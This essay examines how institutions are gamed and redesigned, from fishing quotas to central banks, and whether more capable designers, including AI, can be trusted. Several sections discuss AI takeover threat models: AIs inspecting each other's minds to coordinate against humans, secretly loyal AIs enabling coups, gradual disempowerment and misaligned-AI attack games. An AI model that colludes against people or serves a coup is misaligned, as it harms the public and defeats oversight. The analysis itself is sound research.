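# Trusting the designers of institutions when they are more capable than the people they govern

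## Institutions, gaming, redesign and trust

Economists and political scientists commonly define an institution as a set of rules together with the means of applying them. Constitutions, tax codes, auctions and fishing quotas are all institutions. The rules set what people may do and what happens when they do it. People who are cleverer or better informed than the drafters can often use the rules to get what the drafters hoped to prevent. The usual remedy is to replace the rules with better ones, which requires someone able to write them.

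Complex institutions are hard to redesign, and that difficulty may protect them from clever people. If so, it is unclear whether handing their design to someone more capable solves the problem of trust or only moves it to the new designer. Plato and Juvenal disagreed about whether guardians need guarding. Economists have since modeled the problem, and writers on artificial intelligence have taken it up because a future AI system might draft rules for people who could not have drafted them themselves.

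### The legal game and the true game

In his Nobel prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) defined the "rules of the game" as a list of the moves open to each player and an outcome function, which gives the physical result of every combination of moves. Economists call this pair a mechanism, or game form.

In an invented example, ten boats fish one bay, and the government wants them to kill no more than 100 tonnes of cod a year. It allows each boat to land 10 tonnes, and an inspector weighs the fish on the quay. The legal moves are the skippers' choices about when to sail, what gear to use and which fish to bring ashore, up to the limit. The outcome function maps those choices to the tonnes each boat lands and the number of cod left in the bay.

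Hurwicz used the term "payoff" for how the skippers value that result, as distinct from the result itself. If the price of cod doubles, the payoffs change but the mechanism doesn't. A legislature can affect the payoffs only by changing the mechanism, and some parts of the mechanism, such as how fast cod breed, are beyond its control. Carmona (2002), in *On the Notion of Social Institutions*, quotes an earlier paper in which Hurwicz distinguished what people can design from what physics, resources and technology fix.

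Some theorists use "institution" to mean the settled pattern of behaviour that develops under the rules, rather than the rules themselves. Carmona cites Andrew Schotter as an example and argues that both usages are acceptable. For questions about redesign, it is better to focus on the rules, because people can draft them directly, which they can hardly do with habits.

So far the skippers have had only legal moves. Hurwicz next put the legal game inside a larger one, the "true game", which contains every move a player could physically make. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, uses chess as an example. Either player could grab the other's king, but they don't, mostly because it would harm their reputation outside the game. For the skippers, the true game includes landing fish at night in the next cove and bribing the inspector.

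Hurwicz rejected the claim, which theorists sometimes make, that a good enough set of rules enforces itself. These theorists have in mind a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing only their own move. But the definition compares only legal moves, so a player who cannot gain by any legal change may still gain by an illegal one.

Enforcement succeeds, then, when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones, and there is a strict and a looser way to say so. Write Cᵢ for player i's legal moves and Dᵢ for all of that player's feasible moves, so that Cᵢ lies inside Dᵢ. On the strict standard, every illegal move is worse for the player than some legal move, whatever everyone else does. Hurwicz thought this too demanding, because a normally honest person may see no point in honesty when everyone else cheats. Myerson therefore proposed that the rules count as enforceable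 if, whenever all the others keep to their legal moves, each player's best move is also legal:

for every player i, every legal choice c₋ᵢ by the others and every illegal move dᵢ, there is a legal move cᵢ with Uᵢ(c₋ᵢ, cᵢ) > Uᵢ(c₋ᵢ, dᵢ),

where Uᵢ is the player's payoff.

The bay's quota passes Myerson's test but fails the strict one. Suppose an extra tonne of cod, landed at night, sells for £3,000 and the fine is £10,000. A boat poaching alone has a one in two chance of meeting the inspector, so the expected fine is £5,000 and poaching loses money. If all ten boats poach on the same night, the inspector can follow only one of them, so each skipper's expected fine falls to £1,000 and poaching pays. The quota therefore holds as long as the skippers expect it to hold, which seems true of many real institutions.

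### Gaming, breaking and redesigning

A capable skipper who wants more out of the bay than the government intended has three ways to go about it.

The skipper can game the quota by following the rule as written to get a result it was meant to prevent. The inspector weighs only what reaches the quay, so the skipper throws back small, cheap cod, most of them dead, and fills the 10 tonnes with large ones. Fisheries economists call this high-grading. According to *An Economic Analysis of Highgrading in ITQ Fisheries Regulation Programs* (ITQs are individual quotas that fishers can trade), whether it happens depends on the price gap between good and poor fish, the cost of sorting and discarding, and the cost of catching replacements. If large cod sell for £4 a kilo and small ones for £1, and it costs £2 to throw back a kilo and catch another, the skipper gains £1 on every kilo swapped. If each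 of the ten boats kills 13 tonnes to land 10, the bay loses 130 tonnes of cod, while the inspector accurately records 100 tonnes landed.

The skipper can also break the quota by landing an eleventh tonne at night, which is a move in the true game but not in the legal one.

The last way is to redesign it. The skipper persuades the ministry to replace equal shares with shares based on past landings, and next year lands 20 tonnes with a clear conscience. This breaks no rule and needs no loophole, because the rule has changed.

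Muthoo and Shepsle (2017) make similar distinctions in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, a draft they describe as work in progress. They treat an institution as a "pruning" of the tree of physically possible actions. The rules cut off some branches, and breaking a rule means taking one of those branches. Once the rules are in force, people can follow them, break them, or revise them by whatever procedure the rules provide. This scheme has no separate category for gaming, which counts as following the rules because the high-grading skipper has taken only permitted branches.

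Gaming therefore needs a different remedy. More inspectors or heavier fines will deter night landings, but they do nothing about high-grading as long as the rule counts only fish brought ashore. Somebody has to change what the rule counts, as in a European reform that moved quotas from fish landed to fish caught, which the Scottish Government's *Review of Management Options for the Landing Obligation* describes. Such a change usually makes the rule more work to apply. When Australia's fisheries regulator, AFMA, weighed the costs and benefits of deducting discarded fish from each fisher's quota, the costs included better monitoring by on-board cameras and new databases.

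Britain's rules for small fishing boats were gamed, redesigned and then gamed again. Boats of 10 metres and under had their own share of the national quota and, from May 1993, their own restricted licences. The fishing journalist Phil Lockley recalls in the trade paper *Fishing News* that many builders took the original 10-metre rule to mean registered length, which ran from the foremost part of the stem back to the rudder stock. Anything behind the rudder did not count, so designers drew what he calls really "big" small boats. The authorities feared that such boats might be unstable and changed the measure to overall length. Builders then put more depth, beam and engine power into the same 10 metres, producing boats the trade called "rule-beaters", and some owners of slightly longer boats cut off the bow or moved the stern forward.

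Lockley's history draws partly on his memories as a reporter on the scene, but official figures support what he says about owners cutting down their boats. In Hansard (1998), the record of the British Parliament, the minister Elliot Morley said that about 50 boats had been shortened and relicensed in 1996 and 1997, with no prosecutions, presumably because shortening a boat broke no rule. In March 2000 Morley told Parliament that his ministry had identified more than 20 boats with short-boat licences whose owners appeared to have lengthened them with added structures, which did break the rules (Hansard, 2000). The owners had until the end of June to shorten the boats or get the proper licence.

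The gaming affected the fishery more than those 20 boats could have. The fishermen's federation NFFO, which has an interest in how the quota is divided, estimated that 14 to 17 per cent of the under-10-metre fleet caught 70 per cent of the fleet's quota. It traced the problem to boats built or adapted to fit the limit.

Breaking an institution's rules is sometimes a step towards redesigning them. Muthoo and Shepsle describe how, in 1890, members of the US House of Representatives sat in the chamber but refused to answer to their names, so that the House lacked a quorum. The Speaker, Thomas Reed, counted them as present, which the rules did not allow. A majority backed him, and several weeks later the House adopted rules that gave the Speaker the power he had already used.

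### Who drafts, who enacts, who applies, who obeys

Several parties are involved when a government makes a rule, and they need different kinds of trust. The designer drafts the rule, an enacting body such as a legislature or a minister puts it into force, the operator applies it, and the governed have to live under it. In the bay, these might be a fisheries economist, the minister, the inspector, and the ten skippers along with anyone else who wants the cod stock to last. Hurwicz's own example is American Social Security, where legislation sets out who receives payments, and special agencies check the claims and collect the money.

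The parties can fail separately. A bribed inspector ruins even a well-drafted quota. If the quota is badly drafted, an honest inspector can't fix it, because he weighs only the large cod and never sees the small ones.

One group may also fill several roles. Muthoo and Shepsle point out that some people impose rules on others, while groups such as shareholders or legislators write the rules they themselves live under. Most real cases fall somewhere between. British ministers, for example, gave fishermen a say in redesigning the rules for the under-10-metre fleet by inviting comments. Fishermen and their organisations sent more than 250 replies, and the majority opposed further constraints, according to the June volume of Hansard (2000).

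### Capability and trustworthiness

The question "Can we trust the designer?" combines whether the designer can produce good rules, which is a matter of capability, with whether the designer will do so, which is a matter of trustworthiness. Hurwicz made the same distinction about the people who keep officials honest, who need both the ability and the inclination to discourage bad behaviour.

Suppose the economist who drafts the quota for the bay bases each boat's share on its landings over three past years. An incompetent economist may pick three years in which storms kept the small boats in harbour, without noticing, while a dishonest one whose cousin owns the two largest boats may pick the same years on purpose. The skippers can see that the rule hurts them, but they can't tell from its wording alone whether the harm was intended.

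Greater capability makes the blunder less likely, but it does nothing by itself about the cousin and may make the plan harder to spot. The capability gap is how far the designer exceeds the governed in knowledge, foresight and reasoning skill. An expert committee has this advantage over most voters, and a sufficiently advanced AI system could have it over everybody, including the enacting body.

### The chain of reasoning

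The whole dispute hangs on five steps.

1. Capable parties may game the rules. The better someone is at finding moves the drafters overlooked, the less the rules hold that person back.
2. Rules that are hard to rewrite may resist such parties. A skipper who does badly under the quota cannot simply swap it for a friendlier one. People often credit this to complexity, but being complicated and being hard to change are separate properties. A legislature can amend an enormous tax code every year by simple majority, while a one-sentence clause in a constitution may stand for centuries.
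3. Rules that are hard to rewrite are also hard to repair. Drafters work before they know what circumstances the rules will meet, as Muthoo and Shepsle stress, and the procedure for revision may prove too slow or clumsy when trouble comes. The early United States could amend its Articles of Confederation only if every state agreed, and reformers ended up calling a convention in Philadelphia to replace them.
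4. More capable designers could repair them. They might foresee the high-grading, or understand a tangle of rules that defeats everyone else. Skill helps less where the obstacle is a shortage of votes.
5. Those designers must then be trusted. Someone able to find every loophole is also able to leave one open.

There are four positions on whether more capable designers should rewrite institutions. The first is that people should keep institutions that are hard to rewrite and live with their faults. The economist Robin Hanson comes close to this in *Prefer Law to Values*, where he argues that humans should care more about sharing a law with very capable robots than about the robots' values. The second is that more capable designers should write the rules, because bad rules do harm every day they stay in force. The third is that delegation only moves the question of trust from the rules to whoever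 drafts them. The fourth is that designers need watching, but this doesn't require an endless series of watchers. Hurwicz gave the same answer to Juvenal's question of who will guard the guardians.

Which of these is right depends a good deal on four questions:

- Are complicated rules harder to game, or does each new clause give a clever party more to work with?
- Whom do rules that are hard to change protect: the weak, or whoever was ahead on the day the rules came into force?
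- Is a more capable designer a greater risk to the people who delegate to it, once the better rules are set against the greater room for abuse?
- Can people check a design that they could not have made?

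## The case for keeping institutions that nobody can easily rewrite

### Burke and Hayek on inherited rules

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the politician Edmund Burke attacked the revolutionaries for trying to rebuild society from first principles. He thought that any one person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better when they draw on what earlier generations learned. An old rule has usually been applied in circumstances that its critics haven't thought of. Burke accepted some change, since he believed that a state with no means of changing cannot preserve itself, but he put the burden of proof on the reformer.

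In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–79), the economist Friedrich Hayek explained how rules can reflect knowledge that nobody deliberately put into them. He argued that many rules spread because the groups that followed them did well, and other groups copied those groups or gave way to them. This can happen without anyone understanding why the rules work. Suppose the skippers of the bay have always avoided its northern end in March because their grandfathers did, and cod happen to spawn there then. An economist who counts idle fishing days will see only waste, and so will a much cleverer one unless he thinks to ask about spawning.

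Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of an online book about technology and cooperation, extends this argument to AI. It borrows Hayek's phrase "fatal conceit" for the belief that someone could design an intelligent system in detail and do better than a simple framework in which many parties cooperate and check each other. Its model is the US Constitution, which gives officials only the power their jobs require and sets institutions against each other. This makes government slower, which the chapter considers worth accepting to avoid tyranny.

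A rule can last without being good for the people under it. Slavery, for example, lasted for thousands of years. Hayek himself accepted that inherited law sometimes reaches a dead end and needs legislation to get out, and the third volume of his book contains a model constitution he wrote. Inherited rules are also untested against anything more capable than all of its neighbours, though they have coped with clever individuals and large organisations.

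### Hanson's law-abiding robots

Hanson's argument assumes less than Burke's or Hayek's, because it doesn't require inherited law to be especially wise. He asks readers to imagine having to leave their country for good and choose another. They would want to know whether they could prosper there and whether anyone would rob or kill them. Hardly anyone would choose by the inhabitants' answers to a survey about values. They also wouldn't look for a nation of short, stupid, short-lived people, which is roughly what Hanson's students wanted when he asked them what kind of robots they would like.

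While robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson thinks people should want them to be as capable as possible, so that they make good trading partners, and law-abiding enough to keep the peace. When robots are far ahead, humans will be more like pensioners choosing where to retire. They will have few skills to sell and will live on what they own, so they will mostly need neighbours who respect property. Hanson adds that robots must keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with us. They would rely on that law in their own dealings, so they would lose more by dropping it than by dropping one that protected only humans.

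But if engineers can build a robot that respects the law, why shouldn't they build one that cares about people? One good answer, from the AI researcher Katja Grace, who came to agree with much of Hanson's view, is that outsiders can check obedience to rules more easily than they can check values. An inspector can, with some effort, find out whether a paint company gave its workers proper toilet breaks, but nobody can work out whether the company's policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of human values. An AI's builders may know what values they tried to give it, but everyone else has to take their word for it. Grace allowed one large exception. If the first very capable AI takes control before anyone except its programmer has a say, its values matter most.

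Hanson later made the proposal more concrete in *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers's paper on the singularity, the idea that machines smarter than people might design still smarter ones. Hanson recommended strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, through which an older generation saves for its later years and pays a younger one to preserve particular loyalties. If courts enforced these contracts simply and consistently, the practice would become entrenched. Later generations would hesitate to break it for fear that other contracts, and the social order that depends on them, would collapse too. Chalmers's ideal was a proof that AI systems, and any systems they created, would always have benign values. Hanson thought that even attempting this would require far stricter controls than enforcing contracts, though he conceded that the contracts might not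 work in every scenario.

### Grace's account of why law is stable

None of this explains why very powerful robots would keep obeying the law. Grace at first found Hanson's claim unlikely, but then worked out a mechanism that partly changed her mind. The mechanism starts with a group in which no member is stronger than the rest combined.

Without law, the strongest coalition in such a group takes what it wants until a stronger one forms. The fighting is destructive enough that the group as a whole would be better off stopping, but the current winners gain by carrying on. Law ends the fighting if nearly everyone commits in advance to side with the victim in any smaller conflict, because anyone who attacks a weak member then has to fight nearly everyone else.

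Would-be robbers can escape this only if a majority, weighted by power, changes sides at the same moment, and they have to recruit that majority in secret. Each person they approach can report them and has good reason to, since the rest may punish even those who only kept quiet. As the plotters recruit more people, someone is more likely to notice the plot, and the others will take it more seriously.

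If a majority robs a minority and gets away with it, the winners are left in a smaller group that has just shown it can be done. They should all expect another attempt, and many of them could be the next victims.

An invented example shows how much depends on that expectation. Take a hundred households of equal strength, each with property worth £100,000, and suppose that every raid destroys a fifth of all the property that exists. If 51 households rob the other 49 and the raiding stops there, the 51 share £8 million, or about £157,000 each. But suppose they expect the 51 to split into 26 robbers and 25 victims, and so on until only two households have any property. That takes seven raids and leaves about £2.1 million. None of the 51 can tell whether they will be among the last two, so joining the first raid is worth about £41,000 on average to each of them, less than the £100,000 they would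 have if they left their neighbours alone.

Grace uses "law" to mean this joint commitment rather than the statutes. If politicians made it legal to steal from Lebanese people, she would count that as breaking the law. Her mechanism therefore covers a majority that rewrites the rules to rob a minority, as well as one that uses troops to do it.

The fear of exposure and of being next don't seem unique to humans. Grace was less sure about compassion and conformity, which also help keep people honest but which machines may lack. She tried to separate their effect from that of law by considering people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. Her impression was that even they usually fare much better than they would without law, but she said she hadn't looked into it extensively.

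The mechanism can work even if the weak have no power, as long as the strong are numerous and enough of them uphold the law. If three AI systems together had as much power as everyone else combined, only those three would need to keep a plot secret.

Grace also pointed out that a clear dividing line between groups weakens the protection. When everyone can see who "we" and "they" are, members of the stronger side can each expect the others to join an attack, so they don't need dangerous secret talks to arrange it. They also have less fear of being the next victims, because the line gives them an obvious place to stop, and in the example they can expect to keep their £157,000. Grace therefore hoped for a wide range of robots and robot-human mixtures, with plenty of trade and friendship across the boundary. She thought it would be terrible to start with separate laws for each side. In his comments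 on Chalmers's paper, Hanson similarly suggested playing down the difference between them and us.

The Portuguese Inquisition fits her warning and should also worry Hanson. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) quotes the historian Pieter Emmer on how the Inquisition went after wealthy merchants from families of converted Jews. It took all its victims' assets and used them to find more victims. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to deal with the Portuguese, because they couldn't recover a debt from a partner in prison. Hanson expects this wider damage to contracts to deter such behaviour, but the Inquisition carried on. It was largely autonomous, and the king and the nobility could do little to stop the church.

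### Would the law include humans?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reply to this line of thought in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They doubt that there will be a society of AIs. One system might get far enough ahead to control the world, or several might merge or build a joint successor to serve their combined goals. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is hard to predict, but a plan that needs many competing AIs is unlikely to work if there is only one.

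Their main objection grants that there will be many AIs. Those AIs may well need property rights among themselves, they say, but nothing obliges them to include humans. Human law protects pets and ecosystems only to the extent that humans care about them, and it didn't protect the dodo. Hanson relies on the AIs' fear that a breach against humans would damage trust among themselves. But AIs might go on trusting one another after such a breach, just as a farmer's neighbours go on trading with him even though he takes eggs from his hens.

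AIs might also have ways of trusting each other that humans can't use. They could inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly oversee the building of a third AI that both trust. Humans couldn't propose such a design or tell a fair one from a swindle. Inspections would weaken Grace's mechanism, in which plotters fail because none of them can be sure that the next recruit won't talk. An AI that could read the recruit's mind would know whether the recruit would talk. Because only AIs could take part, the inspections would also draw the kind of clear line between AIs and humans that she warned about.

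Yudkowsky and Soares add a thought experiment about a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The humans who live there have to obey whatever the mice choose by running over a board with options written on it. No one could predict exactly when this arrangement would end, but the humans would very likely end up in charge.

Supporters of shared law have a partial answer. The Foresight Institute chapter attributes humanity's treatment of animals to the lack of any framework for dealing across species, and says that people can still set boundaries with the intelligences they are going to build. It seems right that humans can set the initial boundaries, but this leaves open why the AIs would keep to them afterwards, which is what the mouse city is about. The same chapter warns that AI agents able to read each other's source code might make firmer commitments than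 humans can, and so "out-cooperate" humans.

Hanson's comparison with pensioners is stronger if AIs also expect to become obsolete. Working people tolerate pensions partly because they hope to draw one. An AI system that expected a newer model to overtake it would have a similar reason to keep promises to obsolete humans and AIs, but a system that could upgrade itself indefinitely would not.

### Institutions that no longer need people

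In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that existing institutions would keep serving people, even if nobody attacked them. They describe two ways people keep institutions serving them. The visible way is by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is by doing the work, paying taxes and staffing the army, so a state that neglects its people weakens itself. Kulveit and colleagues think the second way may matter more, and that it is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

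The closest example of a government that doesn't depend on its citizens is a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Because it needs its citizens' taxes less, it has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. If AI systems came to produce most of the wealth, every state could gradually end up in the same position. AI could also replace the security forces. At present, a government cannot treat its soldiers and police or their families too badly, and individual officers can refuse an order.

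Another 2025 paper, *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies the point to seizures of power. A leader who wants to overthrow a constitution has so far needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and others, any of whom might refuse or tip someone off. If AI systems could do their work, and obeyed the leader or were secretly loyal to him, he would no longer need most of those people. In Grace's account, the law stays stable because these same people are likely to betray a plot against it.

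Arguments about gradual disempowerment weaken the case for rigid institutions more than the prospect of open revolt does. A constitution that nobody can amend protects people against amendments, but gradual disempowerment can happen without any. In this scenario, elections continue while politicians rely on AI systems to tell them what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. The law may grow too complicated for citizens to follow without AI help.

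*Gradual Disempowerment* describes what would happen if AI replaced people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out in reply that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI has advanced quickly enough that this assumption is no longer strange, but it remains unproven.

Norway was a democracy for decades before it found oil and has remained one since, so old institutions can evidently outlast a change in where a state's money comes from. This gives Burke's side some support, but Norway still needs its citizens' labor, and we have not seen whether such institutions would survive in a state that didn't.

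To prevent coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose, among other measures, building AI systems that refuse to help with them. A robot soldier that put the constitution above its commander's orders would be very close to what Hanson asked for, but people would have to trust whoever built and inspected it.

### Contracts for AIs

Salib and Goldstein try to make AIs need people again, or at least gain from having them around. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma between humanity and a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human goals. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000, although both could have had 3,000.

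Salib and Goldstein propose small deals between humans and AIs rather than a peace treaty, which wouldn't help because there might be no court left in which to sue after a successful attack. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, and a court could enforce that deal in the ordinary way. The AI would need the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, all of which companies already have. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, which is more than a successful attack would have brought.

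The sum leaves out impatience and the chance that the dealing will stop. Salib and Goldstein say that including discounting would in general only mean that more deals were needed, but this is too optimistic. If each side values the next deal at a fraction δ of the present one, even an endless series is worth only

3 / (1 − δ),

which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Impatience and the risk of a breakdown can together take off no more than 0.06 per cent per deal. With a deal every day, the two sides could live with roughly a one in five chance of a breakdown each year. With one deal a year they would need near certainty. The numbers are only illustrative, as Salib and Goldstein say themselves, but the peace clearly needs frequent trade as well as profitable trade.

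Even then, peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does best to attack first. The game therefore has a violent equilibrium as well as a peaceful one. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would itself make peace more likely, by signalling that humans intend to trade.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a far more capable AI might still want something from humans because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay humans to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better, to save the chips for something it values more.

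This answers Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that humans will have nothing to offer that would make them worth trading with, but only if the AI is short of something that humans don't use up. Humans need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Kulveit and colleagues expect AIs to compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, so they differ from Salib and Goldstein largely over which resource will run short first.

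Salib and Goldstein also support their case with evidence that trade promotes peace. A 1999 review they cite found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. All of those studies concern humans dealing with other humans, so they are weak evidence about parties as unequal as these.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal is also hard to reconcile with the wish to leave institutions alone. AI systems are currently the property of the companies that make them and cannot enforce a contract, so Hanson's condition of one law for both sides doesn't hold. Meeting it would require rewriting a good deal of private law, and the new law would still treat the two sides differently. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their affairs private, because an AI could use those rights to become strong enough to stop trading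 and attack. They might also forbid AIs to invest in weapons or political influence. These restrictions seem sensible, but they create the legal boundary between humans and AIs that Grace hoped to avoid.

### Rewriting the rules and gaming them

Hanson and Grace's arguments for law all concern how hard it is to break or overturn. A plot to do either needs many members, any of whom might talk. But one party can game the law alone and in public, with no secret to reveal. Grace came close to saying this when she noted that people can quietly steal from minorities under the guise of justice.

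A reader who commented on *Chalmers Reply #2* gave an example of each danger. In the first, an example of redesign, 100 trillion AIs vote to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal. They subsidise everyone who already needs to breathe and charge newcomers the market rate for oxygen. A rule that is hard to change could stop this, for instance by requiring the consent of a majority of humans.

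The reader also suggested that a little hyperinflation could make all the old wealth disappear. Suppose a retired woman has a contract, strictly enforced as Hanson recommends, that pays her £30,000 a year for life. If prices double every year, then after ten years her pension will buy what £29 buys today. She still receives every pound on the agreed date, so no court can find a breach, and the AIs that pay her have no reason to fear for their other contracts. A clause linking the pension to prices would have prevented this, but if such contracts had by then become as hard to alter as Hanson hopes, she would struggle to get one added.

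## The case for letting more capable designers write the rules

The retired woman who lost her pension to hyperinflation would have been safe if whoever drafted her contract had foreseen it. The case for capable designers starts from losses like hers. A bad rule does harm for as long as it stays in force, and some people are much better than others at writing good rules.

### Plato's guardians and Brennan's jury

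In the *Republic*, written around 375 BC, Plato compared a democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm. None of them has learned navigation, they insist that nobody can teach it, and they call the one man who studies the stars and winds a useless stargazer. Plato wanted people like the stargazer to rule. His rulers, drawn from a class of guardians, would study mathematics for ten years and philosophical argument for five, then hold lesser offices for fifteen years before ruling at fifty.

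Plato didn't rely on education alone to keep the guardians honest. They would own no land or gold and would live and eat together, so they would have little to gain from misrule. During a discussion of drunkenness in the Republic, one character says it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guardian.

A later dialogue, the *Statesman*, contains an argument against rules that nobody can rewrite. A doctor who goes abroad leaves written instructions for his patients. If he comes home early and finds that a patient's condition has changed, it would be ridiculous to hold him to what he wrote. But in the *Laws*, a work of his old age, Plato wrote that no human being can hold unchecked power without becoming arrogant and unjust. He still thought a ruler with real knowledge and good character would need no laws, but he no longer expected to find such a ruler.

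The political philosopher Jason Brennan makes a modern argument from competence in *Against Democracy* (2016), starting from a criminal trial. If the jurors slept through the evidence, or convicted the defendant because they disliked his face, most people would say that the court may not punish him on that verdict, even if it happens to be correct. Brennan thinks the same standard applies to elections, because voters also impose decisions on people who cannot refuse them. Most voters know little about the policies at stake and have little reason to learn, since one vote almost never changes the result.

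The philosopher David Estlund objects that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule. A doctor may know what a patient should eat, but she has no right to make him eat it. Brennan accepts this. His principle disqualifies incompetent decision-makers without entitling experts to replace them. He would choose between democracy and its alternatives based on which produces more just results.

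In one of Brennan's proposals, everyone votes, gives some personal details and takes a short test of political knowledge. Statisticians then estimate how the same public would have voted if everyone had got full marks, and the government acts on that estimate. Whoever writes the test would have a good deal of power. Brennan suggests letting ordinary citizens choose the questions, because people can often say what a competent voter ought to know even when they don't know it themselves.

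### Why ordinary politics repairs rules slowly

Rules that politicians could change by a simple vote may stay broken for decades. England still bases council tax bands on what each home would have sold for in April 1991, so officials have to estimate a 1991 price even for a newly built house. The government planned to revalue every home for 2007 but postponed it. The problem with using 1991 prices is easy to see, but a minister who corrects them has to face the households whose bills go up.

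In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the United States government should sell radio frequencies, but the country took 34 years to adopt this better method. In the meantime, officials compared applicants at hearings and later, for mobile telephones, drew lots. The lotteries attracted hundreds of thousands of applications, many from people with no plans to run a telephone company. In 1989 one group of winners sold its licence for Cape Cod to Southwestern Bell for $41 million.

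Congress authorised auctions of radio spectrum licences in 1993. The auctions were hard to design because a licence for one city is often worth more to a company that also wins the licence for a neighbouring city. Economists designed a format that let companies bid for many licences at once over many rounds, and other countries copied it.

Better designers clearly helped once Congress had agreed to hold auctions, but Coase's article had not been enough to persuade Congress to hold them. Fixing rules faster as well as better requires giving designers some of the power to decide. Many governments have done this with interest rates.

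### The record of independent central banks

A government that controls interest rates can cut them before an election to create a boom, with the inflation coming afterwards. Firms and workers learn to expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the boom. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out this logic in 1977. One remedy is to let experts who don't stand for election set the rates.

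The early evidence for independent central banks looked strong. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3 per cent inflation a year, while Italy, New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent, averaged between 7 and 9 per cent. Countries with more independent banks didn't seem to have slower growth or higher unemployment. A year earlier, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti had found more mixed results in a study of 72 countries. In poorer countries, the bank's legal independence predicted little about inflation, but how often governments replaced the governor predicted more.

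Later researchers asked whether independence caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued that countries with a powerful financial sector opposed to inflation tend to get both an independent bank and stable prices. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that independence explained almost nothing once they controlled for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade.

In 2010, Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled 59 earlier studies and found that central bank independence had a real effect on inflation after correcting for the tendency to report significant results. But in a separate study of more than 100 countries that year, they found a significant effect in only a minority of them. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) then found lower inflation under more independent central banks across 118 developing countries. Independence probably helps, though by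 less than the 1993 comparison suggested.

Central bankers also work under narrow instructions. In Britain, the Chancellor sets the inflation target, currently 2 per cent, and a committee of nine at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the governor must write the Chancellor a public letter explaining why. The governor wrote several in 2022, when inflation climbed above 11 per cent. The Treasury can overrule the committee in extreme circumstances, and Parliament can abolish the arrangement by a simple majority.

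The best human record of delegation to experts comes from central banking, where officials apply a mandate that somebody else drafted and everyone can check their main target, inflation, each month. In 1997 Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, suggested extending the model to taxes, with politicians setting the broad aims and independent experts working out the code. No large democracy has tried it, and fairness in taxation is much harder to measure than inflation.

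Congress lets American regulatory agencies write rules on subjects they understand better than Congress does. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes the conditions. Congress has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must speak very clearly to hand over a question of major importance. The agency must consult the public and give its true reasons, and judges can check that it did so even when they can't judge the science. Caputo thinks governments and companies could delegate some decisions about AI to AI systems on similar terms, perhaps with an accountable human keeping the final say.

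### A redistribution rule put to the vote

Researchers have also tested whether a machine can design better rules than people. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, used a four-player game. In each round, the players receive coins and decide how many to pay into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent and is then divided among the players according to a rule.

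Suppose four players have ten coins each and the rule divides the fund equally. If all four pay in everything, each gets 16 back. A player who keeps her ten while the others pay in theirs gets 12 from the fund and finishes with 22. Contributions under this rule fell over time, as they usually do in such games.

Koster and colleagues tried two other familiar rules. A "libertarian" rule gives each player 1.6 times their contribution, which removes the temptation to free-ride but leaves poor players poor. A "liberal egalitarian" rule pays people according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed. If one player has ten coins, the other three have two each, and all pay in everything, the fund grows to 25.6 coins and each player gets 6.4. The rich player loses 3.6 coins, so rich players were understandably reluctant to contribute.

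To find a better rule, the researchers collected games from about 4,000 people and trained neural networks to play and vote as those people had. They then used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to search for the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a last set of rounds played for real money.

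| Rival to the AI's rule | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal division | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on perfectly selfish simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

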